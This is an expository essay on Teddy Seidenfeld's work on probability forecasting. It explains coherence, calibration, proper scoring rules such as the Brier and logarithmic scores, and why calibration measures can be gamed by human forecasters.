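# Teddy Seidenfeld on calibration, proper scoring rules and dominated forecasts

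## What do coherence, calibration and proper scoring ask of a forecaster?

A probability forecast is a number announced for an uncertain event, such as 0.7 for rain tomorrow. Judging such a forecast is hard. If tomorrow stays dry, the forecaster was not simply wrong, because she gave dry weather a probability of 0.3. Statisticians and philosophers have tried several standards. Coherence concerns how one person's forecasts fit together. Calibration is a match between forecasts and observed frequencies. Scoring rules penalize each forecast once the outcome is known, and the forecaster with the lower average penalty counts as better.

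Teddy Seidenfeld has worked on the relations between these standards since the early 1980s. He is Herbert A. Simon University Professor of Philosophy and Statistics at Carnegie Mellon University, according to its profile *Teddy Seidenfeld*. He wrote a 1985 paper on calibration by himself and two later papers, *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* (2009) and *Dominating Countably Many Forecasts* (2014), with Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, who are both now on the university's *Emeritus Faculty* list in statistics. All three papers concern what a forecaster who already obeys the rules of probability can learn from how her forecasts turn out, and whether scores, rather than bets, can explain why she should obey those rules in the first place.

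### The subjectivist forecaster

Seidenfeld tests the subjectivist view of probability, whose best-known form is due to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. On this view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and a forecaster must meet three requirements. First, her beliefs must be coherent, which means that they agree with some assignment of probabilities in which none is negative, a certain event gets 1, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities, at least when there are finitely many of them. Second, she must use all the evidence she has, including evidence against her theory. Third, she must learn by conditional probability. If she gave rain a probability of 0.8 on condition that the pressure fell, and she now learns that the pressure fell and nothing more, her new probability for rain is 0.8.

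A forecaster can meet all three requirements without being right. One forecaster can give rain a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, and both meet the requirements if each one's other beliefs are consistent with her forecast. One worry is therefore why anyone should accept the requirements, and a separate one is whether forecasts should also be tested against the actual weather.

### Coherence and the sure loss

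De Finetti's first argument for coherence treats forecasts as prices for bets. A forecaster who announces 0.6 for rain regards 0.6 as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, and she will buy or sell as many of these tickets at that price as an opponent chooses.

She can avoid a sure loss only if her prices for rain and no rain add up to 1. If she announces 0.6 for rain and 0.7 for no rain, the opponent sells her one ticket of each kind for a total of 1.30. Exactly one ticket will pay 1, so she loses 0.30 whether or not it rains. If her prices add up to less than 1, say 0.2 and 0.5, the opponent buys both tickets from her for 0.70 and she has to pay out 1, so she again loses 0.30.

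Schervish and colleagues state the condition in general form in the 2009 paper. Write $I_A$ for a quantity that equals 1 if the event $A$ occurs and 0 if it does not, and $P(A)$ for the announced price. A set of forecasts fails the test if an opponent can choose finitely many events and stakes $c_1,\dots,c_k$, positive or negative, so that for some fixed $\varepsilon>0$

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,\bigl(I_{A_i}-P(A_i)\bigr) < -\varepsilon$$

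in every possible state of the world. Forecasts that pass have *betting coherence* (the papers write coherence with a subscript 1). The forecasts that pass are exactly those that agree with some finitely additive probability, one that adds up over finitely many separate events.

The same test applies to conditional forecasts, using bets that are called off if the condition fails. Suppose the forecaster gives 0.5 to a fall in pressure and 0.2 to a fall followed by rain. Her price for rain conditional on a fall must then be 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. If she says 0.6 instead, the opponent sells her the conditional ticket at 0.6, buys from her a ticket on "fall and rain" at 0.2, and sells her 0.6 of a ticket on "fall" at 0.5. She then loses 0.1 whether the pressure stays up, falls without rain, or falls with rain. This argument covers only prices that she quotes at one time. It doesn't show that she should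 adopt the conditional probability tomorrow if she learns that the pressure has fallen, so the subjectivist states that commitment separately.

According to Schervish and colleagues, de Finetti came to object that a forecaster in the betting test may choose her price to exploit her opponent. Suppose she believes rain has a probability of 0.6 but expects to face someone who is sure of rain and will buy at nearly any price. She does better to announce 0.8 and sell. Her announcement then reflects her opinion of the opponent as much as her opinion of the weather. So de Finetti looked for a second test, without an opponent, in which a penalty replaces the bet and forecasts fail if rival forecasts would receive a smaller penalty whatever happens.

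### Calibration

Calibration is the older and more intuitive of the two ways to compare forecasts with what happens. Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* gives the standard definition: a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30 percent of the events to which she assigns a probability of 30 percent occur, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

Real records seldom look like that. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published one in 1950, for 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecaster had announced a probability of 0.8 or more, it rained half the time. When the forecaster had announced less than 0.2, it rained 7 percent of the time. The forecaster was badly overconfident at the top of the scale but plainly knew something, since rain became more common as the forecasts rose. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, also pointed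 out that a good match between forecasts and frequencies doesn't show that forecasts are useful unless one also knows how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories. Someone who announces the local average every day can match the frequencies perfectly without helping anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

Seidenfeld's 1985 paper goes further and argues that calibration is a poor standard for a coherent forecaster.

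### Scores that an honest forecaster can live with

Brier's main concern was a different one. Forecasters who knew how the Bureau would grade them could hedge or play the system, and announce something other than what they believed. He wanted a grade that gave them no reason to. For a single event, his penalty is the squared difference between the forecast $x$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the average of these penalties, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure.)

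Why does this remove the temptation? Suppose the forecaster believes that rain has probability $p$ and considers announcing $x$. With probability $p$ she will incur $(1-x)^2$, and with probability $1-p$ she will incur $x^2$. Her expected penalty is

$$p(1-x)^2+(1-p)x^2 = (x-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Her forecast doesn't affect the second term. The first is zero when $x=p$ and positive otherwise, so she minimizes her expected score only by announcing her actual probability, $p$. With $p=0.7$, her expected score is 0.21 if she says 0.7, 0.25 if she says 0.9, and 0.30 if she says 1.

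The square is essential here. Take the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead, which looks just as reasonable. The expected penalty becomes

$$p(1-x)+(1-p)x = p+(1-2p)x,$$

a straight line in $x$. For any $p$ above one half the line slopes down, and the forecaster does best to announce 1. For any $p$ below one half she does best to announce 0. With $p=0.7$, honesty now costs her 0.42 in expectation and a false claim of certainty costs her 0.30. A bureau that graded by absolute error would teach its staff never to say "70 percent".

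A scoring rule is *proper* if an honest report always has the best expected score, and *strictly proper* if only an honest report does. A rule that gives a penalty of 1 for a forecast on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise is proper but not strictly proper, because someone who believes 0.7 expects the same penalty from reporting 0.51 or 0.99 as from reporting 0.7. The Brier score and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

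This result has two limits. First, the expected penalty is calculated from the forecaster's own probabilities, so a strictly proper score encourages her to report what she believes, even though her beliefs may be foolish. Second, the result assumes that she cares only about minimizing that expected penalty. If only first place wins a prize, she may do better by reporting more extreme probabilities than she believes.

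### What goes into a Brier score

A Brier score folds calibration together with something else, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated the parts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, offers a much shorter route to Murphy's result. Sort the $N$ days into groups according to what the forecaster said. In group $k$ she announced $x_k$ on $n_k$ days, and the event occurred on a fraction $f_k$ of them. Let $\bar f$ be the frequency over all the days. Then

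$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \tfrac{n_k}{N}(x_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}.$$

The proof needs only the identity that made the Brier score proper, with frequencies in place of beliefs. Within group $k$ the average penalty is $(x_k-f_k)^2+f_k(1-f_k)$. Forecasting $f_k$ on those days would have reduced the average penalty by $(x_k-f_k)^2$, and the average of this reduction over the groups is the miscalibration term. Forecasting $\bar f$ instead of $f_k$ would have added $(f_k-\bar f)^2$ to the penalty, and the average of this increase is resolution. The remaining term is the score for forecasting $\bar f$ every day. Meteorologists call the miscalibration term "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad.

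An invented example shows how the parts trade off. It rains on four days out of ten. The first forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.4 every day. The second gives it 0.9 on five days, four of them wet, and 0.1 on the other five, all dry.

| | Uncertainty | Resolution | Miscalibration | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.4 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

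Only the first forecaster is perfectly calibrated. It rained on 80 percent of the days when the second forecaster said 0.9 and on none of the days when she said 0.1, but this miscalibration worsens her score by only 0.01. Her ability to tell wet days from dry ones improves it by sixteen times as much. Ranking the two by calibration alone would favor the first forecaster, who gives every day the same forecast.

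Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones, regardless of the probabilities announced for each group. A forecaster who announced 0 before every wet day and 1 before every dry one would therefore have the highest possible resolution, 0.24, along with a miscalibration of 1 and the worst possible Brier score. A listener who knew her habit could reverse every forecast and predict the weather perfectly.

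The split also depends on having enough days in each group. If a forecaster never uses the same number twice, every group contains one day and every $f_k$ is 0 or 1, so her resolution is maximal and her entire score is counted as miscalibration. Analysts usually pool nearby forecasts to avoid this, but Siegert notes that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the original score.

*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) showed that proper scores in general can be split in the same kind of way, although only the Brier score gives these simple squared distances. *Calibration in Context* (2026) still uses the same three parts, but calls resolution "discrimination".

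### Two proper scores, two winners

Strict propriety determines what an honest forecaster should announce, but not which of two flawed forecasters is better. Suppose five events all occur. One forecaster gave a probability of 0.99 to four of them and 0.001 to the fifth, while another gave 0.5 to each.

The bold forecaster does better on the Brier score, with an average penalty of about 0.20 against 0.25. Her four good forecasts add almost nothing to her total, and her terrible one adds just under 1, the maximum for a single forecast. She does worse on the logarithmic score, which has no maximum penalty, with an average of about 1.39 against 0.69. The penalty for her one miss is 6.9, and it would have been infinite if she had said 0 instead of 0.001.

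Scores can disagree about which forecaster is better even with far more data than five events. Suppose that an event has a true probability of 0.05 on every occasion, and that one forecaster always says 0.001 while another always says 0.12. In the long run, the first does better on the Brier score: her average is worse than that of a forecaster who always says 0.05 by about 0.002, while the second's is worse by about 0.005. On the logarithmic score the first does worse, with a gap of about 0.15 against 0.03. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) make the general point in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. With unlimited data, the ideal forecaster ranks first under any strictly proper score, but the ranking of the other forecasters can depend on the score.

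*Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule*, a study of forecasts of world events, found that conclusions varied greatly across a wide family of scoring rules. Researchers often report that the choice of score hardly changes their conclusions, which the paper attributes to the small set of popular rules they usually try. There is no agreed way to choose a score. *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* favours the logarithmic score for the way it ranks forecasters and because it is often the least sensitive to a forecaster whose utility is not linear in her score. Machete (2013), in *Contrasting probabilistic scoring rules*, finds no clear criterion for preferring one proper score to another, and shows that the logarithmic score favours errors towards too much uncertainty, while the spherical score, which is also strictly proper, favours errors towards too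 little. Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that the choice has to fit the application. Among public forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score, so the bold forecaster with her one terrible miss would beat a series of coin-flip forecasts on the first site and lose to it on the second.

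## Does a good calibration record show that a forecaster is reliable?

In *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules*, Seidenfeld (1985) concluded that a good calibration record is not a reason to rely on one coherent forecaster rather than another. Proper scores can disagree about which of two flawed forecasters is better. Calibration seems to avoid that problem because anyone can compare the probabilities a forecaster gave with how often the events happened.

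### Recalibration with hindsight

The best case for calibration comes from a theorem by Schervish. A forecaster's finished record can be recalibrated by replacing each probability of rain she announced with the frequency of rain on the days when she announced it. If it rained on 40 percent of the days when she said 0.7, all those forecasts become 0.4. Anyone who had relied on the recalibrated forecasts would have done at least as well as by relying on the originals, whatever decision they faced.

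Suppose an organiser can hire a tent for 50 a day, or go without and lose 100 if it rains. He hires one whenever the probability of rain is above one half. If he trusts the forecast of 0.7, he pays 50 every day. If he uses the observed frequency of 0.4 instead, he goes without and loses 40 a day on average. The same reasoning works for other decisions, because he takes the same action on every day with the same forecast, and the observed frequency leads him to the single action that costs least over those days.

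Seidenfeld objects that the counterpart's forecasts depend on the complete record, so they become available only after the decisions have been made. The theorem also compares a forecaster only with her own counterpart, so it gives no reason to prefer a calibrated forecaster to someone else who is less well calibrated but better at telling wet days from dry ones.

The objection about timing is weaker now than it was in 1985. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, proved that a simple rule does nearly as well without hindsight. When the forecaster says 0.7, announce instead the frequency of rain on the *earlier* days when she said 0.7. If she uses $m$ different numbers, then after $t$ days the Brier score of these corrected forecasts exceeds the counterpart's by at most

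$$\frac{m(\ln t+1)}{t}.$$

For a forecaster who rounds to the nearest ten percent, and so has eleven numbers to choose from, the bound is about 0.087 after 1,000 days and 0.011 after 10,000. It holds for any weather and any forecasts, even if an adversary picks both. The $n$th time she uses a number, lacking hindsight worsens her score by at most $1/n$, and these amounts add up so slowly that their average approaches zero.

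A listener can therefore get most of the counterpart's advantage in Brier score while it is still useful, though this may take years of forecasts. The bound doesn't cover every decision a listener might face. A forecaster who wants to correct *herself* in this way has a further problem.

### Relabelling a coherent forecaster

Suppose a rule $g$ replaces every probability $p$ that a coherent person holds with a new number $g(p)$. Seidenfeld points out that the new numbers will be incoherent unless $g$ changes nothing.

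The argument uses only additivity. If two events exclude each other and she gives them probabilities $a$ and $b$, she gives $a+b$ to the event that one or the other happens. For the new numbers to be coherent as well, $g$ has to satisfy

$$g(a+b)=g(a)+g(b), \qquad g(1)=1.$$

Suppose she considers a fair lottery with $n$ tickets. Each has a probability of $1/n$ of winning, and the $n$ relabelled probabilities must add up to 1, so $g(1/n)=1/n$. Adding up $k$ tickets gives $g(k/n)=k/n$, so $g$ leaves every fraction unchanged. It also leaves irrational probabilities unchanged, because $g$ never falls as $p$ rises and there are fractions arbitrarily close to any such number on both sides. For example, a rule that turned 0.7 into 0.4 would give a block of seven tickets out of ten a probability of 0.4, even though the tickets' individual probabilities of 0.1 add up to 0.7.

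Dawid considered whether a forecaster who learns each outcome before making the next forecast could leave the lottery alone and correct only her rain forecasts. Her past record is already part of the evidence behind today's 0.7, so if she moves to 0.4 because of that record, she has given one event two probabilities on the same evidence. "If you wish to recalibrate sequential forecasts, you are being incoherent," he wrote. But if she answers a hundred questions at once and sees some of the answers afterwards, those answers are new evidence, and she can revise her other probabilities by ordinary conditioning.

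### The trick coin

A forecaster can also have a terrible calibration record without having done anything wrong. In Seidenfeld's example, she knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and she thinks the two equally likely. She must forecast 100 tosses before seeing any of them, so her honest forecast is 0.5 for heads on every toss. But the coin will land the same way every time, and the frequency of heads will be either 0 or 100 percent, as far from 50 percent as possible. Although she knows this in advance, it gives her no reason to change any of her forecasts.

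The problem is that events may depend on one another. It makes sense to expect half of her "50 percent" events to occur only if they are independent enough for the frequency to settle near one half, and the results of one election in neighbouring districts, for example, may not be. If she could watch the tosses, she would say 0.5 for the first and then 0 or 1 for the other 99. Feedback almost removes the problem here, and calibration looks much more promising as a test of reliability for forecasters who get it.

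### The long run

Pratt, in an unpublished paper of 1962, and Dawid, in a more general form, proved what a coherent forecaster with feedback must believe about her own calibration. Each day she announces a probability for rain tomorrow, and the next day she sees the weather. An examiner picks days on which to test her. He may use any rule he likes (every day, days after rain, days when she says something close to 0.3), but he has to decide on each day before he sees its outcome, since otherwise he could pick only the dry ones. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on the $i$th day he picks and 0 if not, and let $q_i$ be her forecast for that day. If he goes on picking days forever, she must give probability 1 to

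$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-q_i)\to 0,$$

which means that the frequency of rain and her average forecast come together.

The proof looks at a different sum, in which later errors count for less:

$$U_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Y_i-q_i}{i}.$$

By her own probabilities, each new term has an expected value of zero given everything that came before. $U_n$ is therefore a *martingale*, a quantity that behaves like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The terms are uncorrelated and the variance of each $Y_i-q_i$ is at most 1/4, so the expected square of $U_n$ never exceeds $\tfrac14(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots)=\pi^2/24$, or about 0.41. A martingale whose expected square stays bounded converges with probability 1. When $U_n$ converges, the average of the errors $Y_i-q_i$ goes to zero, by Kronecker's lemma.

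So a forecaster who thinks that each day has a 0.9 chance of rain, whatever happened before, is almost sure that she will be calibrated, and a rival who thinks the chance is 0.1 is almost sure that he will be. Seidenfeld therefore calls long-run calibration "otiose". Telling a coherent forecaster to aim for it adds nothing to telling her to be coherent, at least if her probabilities are countably additive. He warns about that condition in his appendix.

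Dawid had used the same theorem to argue against coherence. A coherent forecaster must give her own miscalibration a probability of zero, so no record, however bad, could lead her to raise that probability. But real forecasters are seldom well calibrated, and no sensible one is certain that she will be. Dawid wanted to keep what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that no real possibility should get probability zero. He proposed that a forecaster treat her own probabilities as a hospital would treat a diagnostic computer program, and repair or replace them when they plainly conflict with the results. He conceded that this is incoherent, and that nobody can guarantee it would work better.

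In a published comment on Dawid's paper, Kadane did not find the forecaster's certainty unreasonable, since it concerns an infinite limit and no finite run of bad forecasts contradicts it. He also observed that no human being can have the probabilities the theorem assumes. The forecaster would need to list every observation and discovery that might ever bear on the weather, and decide in advance how she would respond to each.

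Kadane's observation seems to me to partly support each side. If a forecaster really had settled all her responses in advance, a bad record would give her no reason to reconsider.

But no actual forecaster has done so, and a real forecaster can learn from a bad record that the numbers she announced were a poor approximation to what she would have believed on reflection. So Dawid's advice still makes sense for her, though Seidenfeld is right about the ideal forecaster.

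### Is such certainty arrogant?

Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, made the forecaster's certainty look worse by proving that every forecasting method fails to be calibrated on sequences of weather that are "typical" in a topological sense. This sense can be explained by a game in which two players take turns extending a record of snowy and snowless days, each adding as many days as they like. Player 1 wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the resulting infinite record, and Player 2 wants the opposite. If Player 2 can always win, the records on which the forecaster is calibrated are topologically rare.

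Player 2 can always win. On her turns she makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and keeps it dry otherwise. Forecasts below 0.5 are then too low by at least 0.5, and the rest are too high by at least 0.5. If she continues long enough, the average error in one of the two groups will reach 0.25, whatever happened earlier. She can repeat this at every turn, so the record never converges to calibration. Coherent forecasters are thus certain that they will succeed at a task at which, in this sense, they typically fail. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot extended the complaint to theorems implying that Bayesians are sure they will converge to the truth, and argued that these theorems make a kind of arrogance rationally mandatory.

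Seidenfeld and his co-authors replied in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018) that the topological standard defeats itself, because it requires extreme opinions about matters such as long-run frequencies. In the same game, Player 2 can add enough snowy days at one turn to push the overall frequency of snow above 99 percent, then enough dry days at the next to push it below 1 percent. So on a "typical" record, the frequency of snow swings back and forth forever. Someone who took typicality as a guide to belief would have to be confident that this will happen, and that confidence is itself immodest. Seidenfeld and his co-authors propose another standard of modesty, under which people with rival scientific opinions should respond to new facts in a way that can resolve their disputes. A later paper, *Pride and Probability*, finds that convergence to the truth is topologically typical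 for several natural classes of problems and atypical for some others.

The reply removes Belot's reason for treating miscalibration as the normal case, but it doesn't make a good record any more informative. A good record may also be poor evidence of reliability because a forecaster can achieve one without knowing any meteorology. As Foster and Hart recount, Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who partly randomises her forecasts can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather. She needs only the past record and a suitable procedure. Foster and Hart conclude that one should test experts by their Brier scores and not by calibration alone.

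### Gaming a calibration score

Over a finite period, a forecaster can also improve her calibration record by announcing probabilities she doesn't believe. Seidenfeld imagines a forecaster at the end of the year who is sure that it will rain tomorrow. So far it has rained on 47 percent of the days when she said "50 percent". Forecasting rain with certainty would leave that figure unchanged. If she says "50 percent" instead and it rains, the figure moves closer to 50. With 100 such days behind her, it would rise to about 47.5 percent, but she would have told her listeners that rain was only as likely as not when she was sure of it.

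It rains in Chicago on about a fifth of days, so a forecaster there who says 20 percent every day of the year will be almost perfectly calibrated. Her Brier score will be about 0.16, which is worse than the 0.13 that forecasters usually achieve.

In the terms of the previous section, a calibration score is improper, and two days are enough to prove it. Suppose the forecaster thinks that every long-run frequency of rain between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Her honest forecast for the first day is 1/2. For the second it is 2/3 if the first day was wet and 1/3 if it was dry. She never uses the same number twice, so her whole Brier score counts as miscalibration. Its expected value is

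$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac29\right)\approx 0.236.$$

If she says 0.5 on both days, the two forecasts fall into one group. She expects the outcomes to match with probability 2/3, which gives a miscalibration of 0.25, and to differ with probability 1/3, which gives zero.

| Reports | Expected miscalibration | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 0.5 on both days | 0.167 | 0.25 |

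The calibration score favours the forecaster who ignores what she learned on the first day, and the Brier score favours the honest one.

### Can a calibration measure be truthful?

The temptation to misreport probabilities in this example might come from its tiny groups, and a longer record or a better formula might remove it. Computer scientists have recently studied this question. They call a calibration measure *truthful* if the forecaster minimises her expected error by announcing her real probabilities.

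Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, found that existing measures are far from truthful. One of their examples, adapted from Qiao and Valiant, works on records of any length. In each block of three days, a fair coin decides whether the first is wet or dry, the second is sure to be dry, and the third is sure to be wet. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 300 days, the frequency of rain on her 100 "50 percent" days will typically miss one half by about five percentage points. A strategic forecaster can use the year-end trick in every block. She also starts with 0.5. If the first day is wet, she says 0.5 again on the day she knows will be dry, and if it is dry, she says 0.5 on the day she knows will be wet. Each block therefore adds one wet day and one dry day to her "50 percent" group, which makes her perfectly calibrated, but her Brier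 score is twice as bad as the honest forecaster's, about 0.167 against 0.083.

Proper scores such as Brier's are truthful, but they do not measure calibration alone. A forecaster who says 0.5 for a fair coin is as well calibrated as anyone can be, but her Brier score stays at 0.25 however long she forecasts. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a measure that goes to zero for her, stays large for miscalibrated forecasters, and is also truthful. They came close by scoring a random half of the days. The forecaster can't tell which of her past errors will count, so she gains little from trying to offset them. An honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy could achieve.

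Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, studied the simpler case where the forecaster makes all her forecasts before she sees any outcome. They first proved that, on a broad family of existing measures, a forecaster who replaces all her forecasts with their average never does worse, whatever the outcomes. For a measure that adds up the size of each group's net error, this is because averaging puts all the forecasts in one group, where those that were too high cancel those that were too low.

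Their own measure removes the advantage of pooling. Choose a cut-off $q$ at random between 0 and 1, and divide the $T$ forecasts $r_t$ into those below $q$ and the rest. In each of the two groups add up the errors $r_t-y_t$, where $y_t$ is the outcome, and square the total. Add the two squares, divide by $T^2$, and average over all values of $q$. If the outcomes are independent and have probabilities $p_t$, the expected square for a group $B$ is

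$$\Bigl(\sum_{t\in B}(r_t-p_t)\Bigr)^2+\sum_{t\in B}p_t(1-p_t).$$

The second part's total over both groups is the same however the forecaster sorts her days. The first part is zero if she is honest, so she can't do better than to tell the truth.

Seidenfeld's trick coin shows that this result requires independence. If the forecaster honestly says 0.5 for all 100 tosses, her error on this measure is 0.25. If she says 0.4 for fifty tosses and 0.6 for the other fifty, the cut-off falls between the two forecasts one time in five, and her error drops to 0.226 whichever coin it is.

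Forecasters who see outcomes as they go can't have a perfectly truthful measure at all. Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, proved that no measure can be exactly truthful for them if it also goes to zero for calibrated forecasts and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. This holds even for independent outcomes. Suppose that rain has a probability of one half on each of the first $n$ days and is certain on the next $n$. Very occasionally, the first $n$ days will all be dry. An honest forecaster then has $n$ forecasts of 0.5 without a drop of rain, and looks badly miscalibrated. If she goes on saying 0.5 through the wet days, she ends up with a perfect record. She can be honest on every other occasion and cheat only on this one, and her expected error will be lower than if she never cheated. (This version assumes that the order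 of the days doesn't affect the measure, and the full proof does without that assumption.)

Such occasions are extremely rare, however, and the paper also shows how to make the gain from cheating negligible. Its method takes a standard calibration measure, subtracts an allowance for chance error, and adds a small amount of Brier score. The ratio of the honest forecaster's expected error to the lowest attainable expected error then approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the record grows.

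Seidenfeld is thus right that the calibration measures in common use are improper. For sequential forecasts, redesigning the measure can reduce this fault until it hardly matters, but cannot remove it completely. Even a perfectly truthful measure of calibration, however, would not identify the better forecaster. Hartline and colleagues' measure gives every calibrated forecaster the same expected error, so the Chicago forecaster who always says 20 percent would tie with a calibrated expert who can predict storms.

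Seidenfeld advises choosing a proper score that fits the decision. The organiser with the tent can use his own costs. Each forecaster's score is what he would have spent by following her: 50 for every day on which she put the probability of rain above one half, and 100 for every other day on which it rained. No forecaster can lower her expected score by misreporting her beliefs, and the one with the lowest total would have saved him the most money.

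## Can coherence be defended by scores instead of bets?

A proper score can rank forecasters who already obey the rules of probability. De Finetti wanted to use one to show why anyone should obey those rules in the first place. A forecaster who bets might misstate her price to exploit her opponent, so de Finetti's second test replaces bets with the Brier score, which needs no opponent.

Forecasts have *scoring coherence* if, for every finite set of them, no rival forecasts would receive a lower total penalty in every possible state of the world. De Finetti proved that, under the Brier score, forecasts pass this test if and only if they pass the betting test.

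### The nearest coherent forecast

His proof is geometric. If a forecaster gives 0.6 to rain and 0.7 to no rain, her forecasts are the point (0.6, 0.7) in a square. The possible outcomes are two corners of the square, (1, 0) for rain and (0, 1) for no rain. Coherent pairs add up to 1, so they form the straight line between these corners. Her total penalty is the squared distance from her point to the corner for the actual outcome.

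Now move her point to the nearest place on the line, by taking 0.15 off each forecast.

| Forecasts for rain and no rain | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

The coherent pair does better by 0.045 in both cases. The move meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance to each corner falls by the squared length of the move, 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045.

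With more events, the coherent forecasts fill a region instead of a line, and the improvement can be larger in some states than in others. Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, discuss a forecaster who gives 0.95 to one event and 0.55 to another that must occur whenever the first does, as if heavy rain were likelier than rain. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.75 for both. They reduce the penalty by 0.08 if it rains heavily, 0.08 if it stays dry, and 0.48 if it rains lightly. Forecasts of 0.6 for heavy rain and 0.9 for rain also beat the original ones in every state.

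No rival forecast can score better than a coherent forecaster's in every state. If one did, it would also have a better expected score by her own probabilities, but under a strictly proper score no forecast has a better expected score than her honest report.

### Distance under other scores

That last argument works for any strictly proper score, but the right angle belongs to squared distance. Predd and colleagues replaced it with a more general measure, the Bregman divergence. Write $s(1,x)$ and $s(0,x)$ for the penalties on a forecast $x$ when the event occurs and when it does not, with no penalty for a perfect forecast. Define

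$$\varphi(x)=-\bigl[x\,s(1,x)+(1-x)\,s(0,x)\bigr],$$

which is minus the penalty that an honest forecaster expects when she believes $x$. If the score is continuous and strictly proper, $\varphi$ is a smooth curve that bends upwards everywhere. The divergence from $x$ to $y$ is the height of the curve at $y$ above its tangent at $x$:

$$d(y,x)=\varphi(y)-\varphi(x)-\varphi'(x)(y-x).$$

When $y$ is the outcome, 1 or 0, this height is exactly the penalty on $x$. For the Brier score it equals $(y-x)^2$. Adding the divergences for several events gives a kind of distance between whole sets of forecasts, and the nearest coherent set $\pi$ to an incoherent set $f$ satisfies

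$$d(v,\pi)\le d(v,f)-d(\pi,f)$$

for every possible outcome $v$. So switching from $f$ to $\pi$ saves at least $d(\pi,f)$ whatever happens. Under the logarithmic score, the nearest coherent pair to (0.6, 0.7) is about (0.445, 0.555), and it saves 0.095 whether or not it rains.

### A proof from decision theory

Predd and colleagues covered continuous scores and unconditional forecasts. In 2009, Schervish and colleagues added discontinuous scores and conditional forecasts, which are penalized only if the condition holds. They treated each set of forecasts as an option in a decision and its total score as the loss.

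Their proof starts from the fact that incoherent forecasts are not the best choice under any probability assignment. With a strictly proper score, the best forecasts under a given assignment are its own probabilities, which are coherent. (For a forecast conditional on an event of probability zero, any number is equally good.) Someone who gives rain a probability of $p$ should announce $p$ for rain and $1-p$ for no rain. These add up to 1, so they cannot be 0.6 and 0.7.

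It doesn't follow immediately that one rival beats the incoherent forecasts in every state, because different probabilities might favour different rivals. A minimax theorem closes this gap. Let $L_j(f)$ be the total penalty for the incoherent forecasts $f$ in state $j$. Let $\delta$ be a rival, possibly a *randomised* forecast, which means a lottery over sets of forecasts, and let $L_j(\delta)$ be its average penalty. If the penalties for $f$ are finite, there are "least favourable" probabilities $u_j$ for the states such that

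$$\inf_{\delta}\max_j\,[L_j(\delta)-L_j(f)]=\inf_{\delta}\sum_j u_j\,[L_j(\delta)-L_j(f)].$$

The right side is negative, because $f$ is not the best choice under the probabilities $u_j$ either. The left side is therefore negative too, so some rival has a lower penalty than $f$ in every state. Pearce proved a result of this kind in 1984 for a finite list of options, and Schervish and colleagues extended it to forecasters, who can choose any numbers between 0 and 1.

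If the scores are continuous, some rival reaches the minimum and is the best choice under the probabilities $u_j$. The forecasts that match those probabilities do just as well, so a coherent set of forecasts beats $f$ without a lottery. With the Brier score and the forecasts 0.6 and 0.7, this gives de Finetti's answer again. If rain has probability $u$, the expected penalty is $2u(1-u)$ for the best rival and $0.45+0.2u$ for the original forecasts. The rival's advantage is smallest at $u=0.45$, where it is 0.045.

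The theorem assumes that the total penalty is the sum of the penalties on the separate forecasts, though each event may have its own score. It covers finitely many forecasts at a time, and infinite sets raise separate problems. It also allows penalties of plus infinity but not minus infinity. To show why, the paper constructs a strictly proper score that gives a penalty of minus infinity to a forecast of 0 when the event does not occur. A forecaster could then give heavy rain a probability of 1 and rain a probability of 0, and no other forecasts could get a lower total penalty on a dry day.

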